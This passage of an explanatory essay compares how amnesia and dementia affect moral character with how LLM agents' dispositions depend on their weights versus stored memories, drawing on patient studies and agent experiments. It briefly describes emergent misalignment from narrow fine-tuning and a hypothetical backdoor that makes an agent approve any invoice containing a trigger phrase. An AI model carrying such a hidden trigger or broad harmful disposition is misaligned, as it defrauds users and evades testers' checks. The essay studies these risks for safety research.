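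Relatives also reported that the patients had become more easily overwhelmed, more dependent and more withdrawn. Forgetting may indirectly cause some of these changes. For example, a person may seem to lack initiative because they cannot remember what they meant to do.

The study involved only five patients, all with the same rare illness, and measured what they said about imaginary situations, not how they treated people. Other studies have examined the question, including *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016). *Episodic processes in moral decisions* (Hunsberger, Keane and Verfaellie, 2021) describes the results across studies as inconsistent.

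The opposite pattern occurs in frontotemporal dementia, a disease that mainly affects the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, about half of patients behave sociopathically, and they start breaking social rules early in the disease, while their memory is relatively intact. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, describes a study of 26 of these patients, 26 people with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew moral norms, but the patients with frontotemporal dementia had trouble making quick, emotional moral judgements, so a person can evidently remember a rule after losing the disposition to follow it.

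### What relatives notice

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols asked which symptoms make a patient seem like a different person. They recruited 248 volunteers, mostly patients' spouses, from online support groups for three diseases, including amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison. The volunteers rated the patient's symptoms, how much each of 64 traits had changed, and whether the patient still seemed to be the same person.

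| Disease | Patients | "Same person underneath" (1 to 5) | "Seems like a stranger" (1 to 4) | Effect on daily functioning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 58 | 4.22 | 1.41 | 4.05 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 114 | 3.37 | 2.02 | 3.81 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 2.99 | 2.30 | 3.92 |

Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed, although the three diseases disrupted daily life to a similar degree. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in moral change was associated with a 0.73-standard-deviation increase in perceived identity change. For amnesia, the figure was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

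The result for Alzheimer's disease alone is less decisive. The coefficient was about 0.5 for moral change and 0.28 for amnesia. The amnesia coefficient was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the study could have missed a moderate effect. In a separate study, *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship*, memory symptoms did not correlate with how much continuity spouses felt in their relationship.

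These studies measure other people's impressions. In Strohminger and Nichols's survey, the same relative rated both the patient's traits and identity, so a general feeling that "he has changed" could have affected both ratings. Which traits count as moral is also debatable. *Putting your money where your self is* points out that conscientiousness, for instance, can be classed as either morality or personality. The survey therefore shows that memory loss affects how relatives see a patient less than moral change does, but it does not show that memory loss leaves character unchanged.

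*Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* reviews cases of people with severe memory loss who could still judge their own traits accurately. One was W.J., a student who could not recall any events from the previous six months five days after a head injury. But describing one's own personality is closer to semantic memory than to habit, so the survival of a trait does not by itself show that it belongs to nondeclarative memory.

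### Dispositions trained into weights

If the mapping holds for an agent, dispositions trained into the weights should survive when the context is emptied, and dispositions based on notes should disappear with the notes. Part of this follows from P(output | θ, C), because deleting notes changes the context C but not the weights θ. Experiments are needed to find out how much of an agent's conduct depends on its weights and how much on its notes, and whether a trained disposition still shows when the context is empty.

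Training can create broad dispositions. In emergent misalignment, the effect mentioned earlier, models became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, and their self-descriptions reflected the change even with no examples in their context.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. The model's internal response to each question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted some of this variation. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training examples and the test questions, which may help explain why the behaviour spread. Varying the learning schedule yielded no strong alternative that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general.

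A trained disposition may also show only under certain prompts. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an agent to approve any invoice that contains a particular phrase. With an empty context the agent seems normal, but the disposition is still in its weights and shows when an invoice contains the phrase. A milder case is the model from Fast-Slow Training, which predicted program output much less accurately without its prompt. Claparède's patient might likewise have shown no sign of her fear until he held out his hand. A tester therefore has to try many prompts before concluding that clearing the context has removed a disposition.

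### Notes that change conduct

A single note usually changes little. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) measured how adding one memory to the context changed an agent's next action in simulated household tasks, with the weights fixed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of the possible actions with the memory, P, and without it, Q:

JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

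where M is the average of P and Q. Suppose an agent opens a drawer with probability 0.6 and walks away with probability 0.4. A note that makes the two equally likely gives a divergence of about 0.005, while one that cuts the probability of opening the drawer to 0.1 gives about 0.15. Across 2,785 candidate memories, most values were close to zero, and a small number were much larger.

Many notes together can have a broader effect. *Shachi* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents based on GPT-4o mini took part in a simulated social network or economy, then took a test of cognitive biases with their memories intact. Memories of the social network increased the agents' preference for immediate rewards and their bias towards their own group. Memories of the economy made them value their own possessions more and reduced their aversion to losses. The experiment was run only three times, and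 the explanations for these shifts are tentative.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, where they let 50 agents communicate freely on three simulated social platforms. All the agents used the same model, but each had its own persona prompt, a fixed description of a character, and wrote its own memories. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then swapped persona prompts or memories between copies of agents and gave the copies personality tests.

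The table gives the results for one pair of agents. A distance of 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents' results, and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. The last figure is calculated from the published differences.

| Persona prompt | Memories | Distance from the ordinary agents' centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.18 (average for all ordinary agents) |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.66 |
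| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 0.64 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | About 0.88 |

The new memories alone added 0.48 and the new persona alone added 0.46, each more than half of the 0.70 that both added together. The interaction was therefore about −0.24. The persona and the memories partly duplicated each other, probably because the authoritarian agent had written its memories in character. Across 20 pairs, swapping either the memories or the persona moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the other agent in its pair, with memories having a slightly larger effect.

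The researchers also swapped two agents' memories and conversation state, then restarted the simulation. From its next turn, each agent behaved as the other had, despite keeping its own persona prompt. Because the conversation state moved too, this test does not show what effect the saved memories would have had alone. All the swaps involved the same authoritarian agent, one simulated world and one model, so other personas might resist new memories better.

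Persona prompts and memories are both text in the context window, so the differences between these agents did not depend on differences in their weights. This supports the second half of the prediction, although Alisch and colleagues exchanged memories instead of deleting them. The weights still mattered, since agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air formed more connections and kept more long-term partners than those based on Qwen.

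Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times with the same personas, starting each run without memories from earlier ones. Of 37 measures of the agents' social behaviour, 32 were stable across the runs. Pairs that formed a lasting relationship in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict, though this held only for the main combination of model and personas. Some social preferences therefore came from the weights and persona prompts together and did not depend on memories of earlier runs.

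### Exact deletion and a single brain

The good-guy experiment shows how memory loss in an agent differs from memory loss in a patient. Suppose an agent with fixed weights reads the two biographies, saves a note and then loses both the note and the conversation. When it next sees the photographs, it has no trace of the biographies, so it should prefer the good man no more often than if it had never read them. The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome still preferred him because the experience had changed their brains in a way they could not consciously recall. An agent would behave like them only if its software had changed its weights as well, as TMEM does when it trains an adapter during a task.

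A developer could also produce the human pattern by editing a note in the retrieval store. If the note reads "Avoid this supplier because it sent two false invoices", deleting everything after "supplier" leaves the agent with a dislike it cannot explain. The preference and its cause were both in the store, whereas in people they seem to depend on different memory systems. So an agent that keeps a preference without its reason may not hold that preference in its weights.

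Alisch and colleagues could copy an agent, change only its memories and test the copy without disturbing the original. No experimenter can do this with a person. The damage that causes amnesia may also affect imagination, as it did in the patients with hippocampal damage, and dementia spreads to other abilities. Patients who become amnesic as adults also developed their character while their memory still worked. Experiments on agents are therefore easier to interpret, but less informative about people, whose memories and character develop together in one brain.

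Alisch and colleagues warn that a safety constraint that works when an agent is first deployed may fail after the agent has built up memories. Testing the agent with an empty store would miss this. Clearing the store can also make an agent less cautious, because some of its caution may exist only in its notes. For example, a user who deletes an agent's history for privacy may also delete the note that made it double-check payments.
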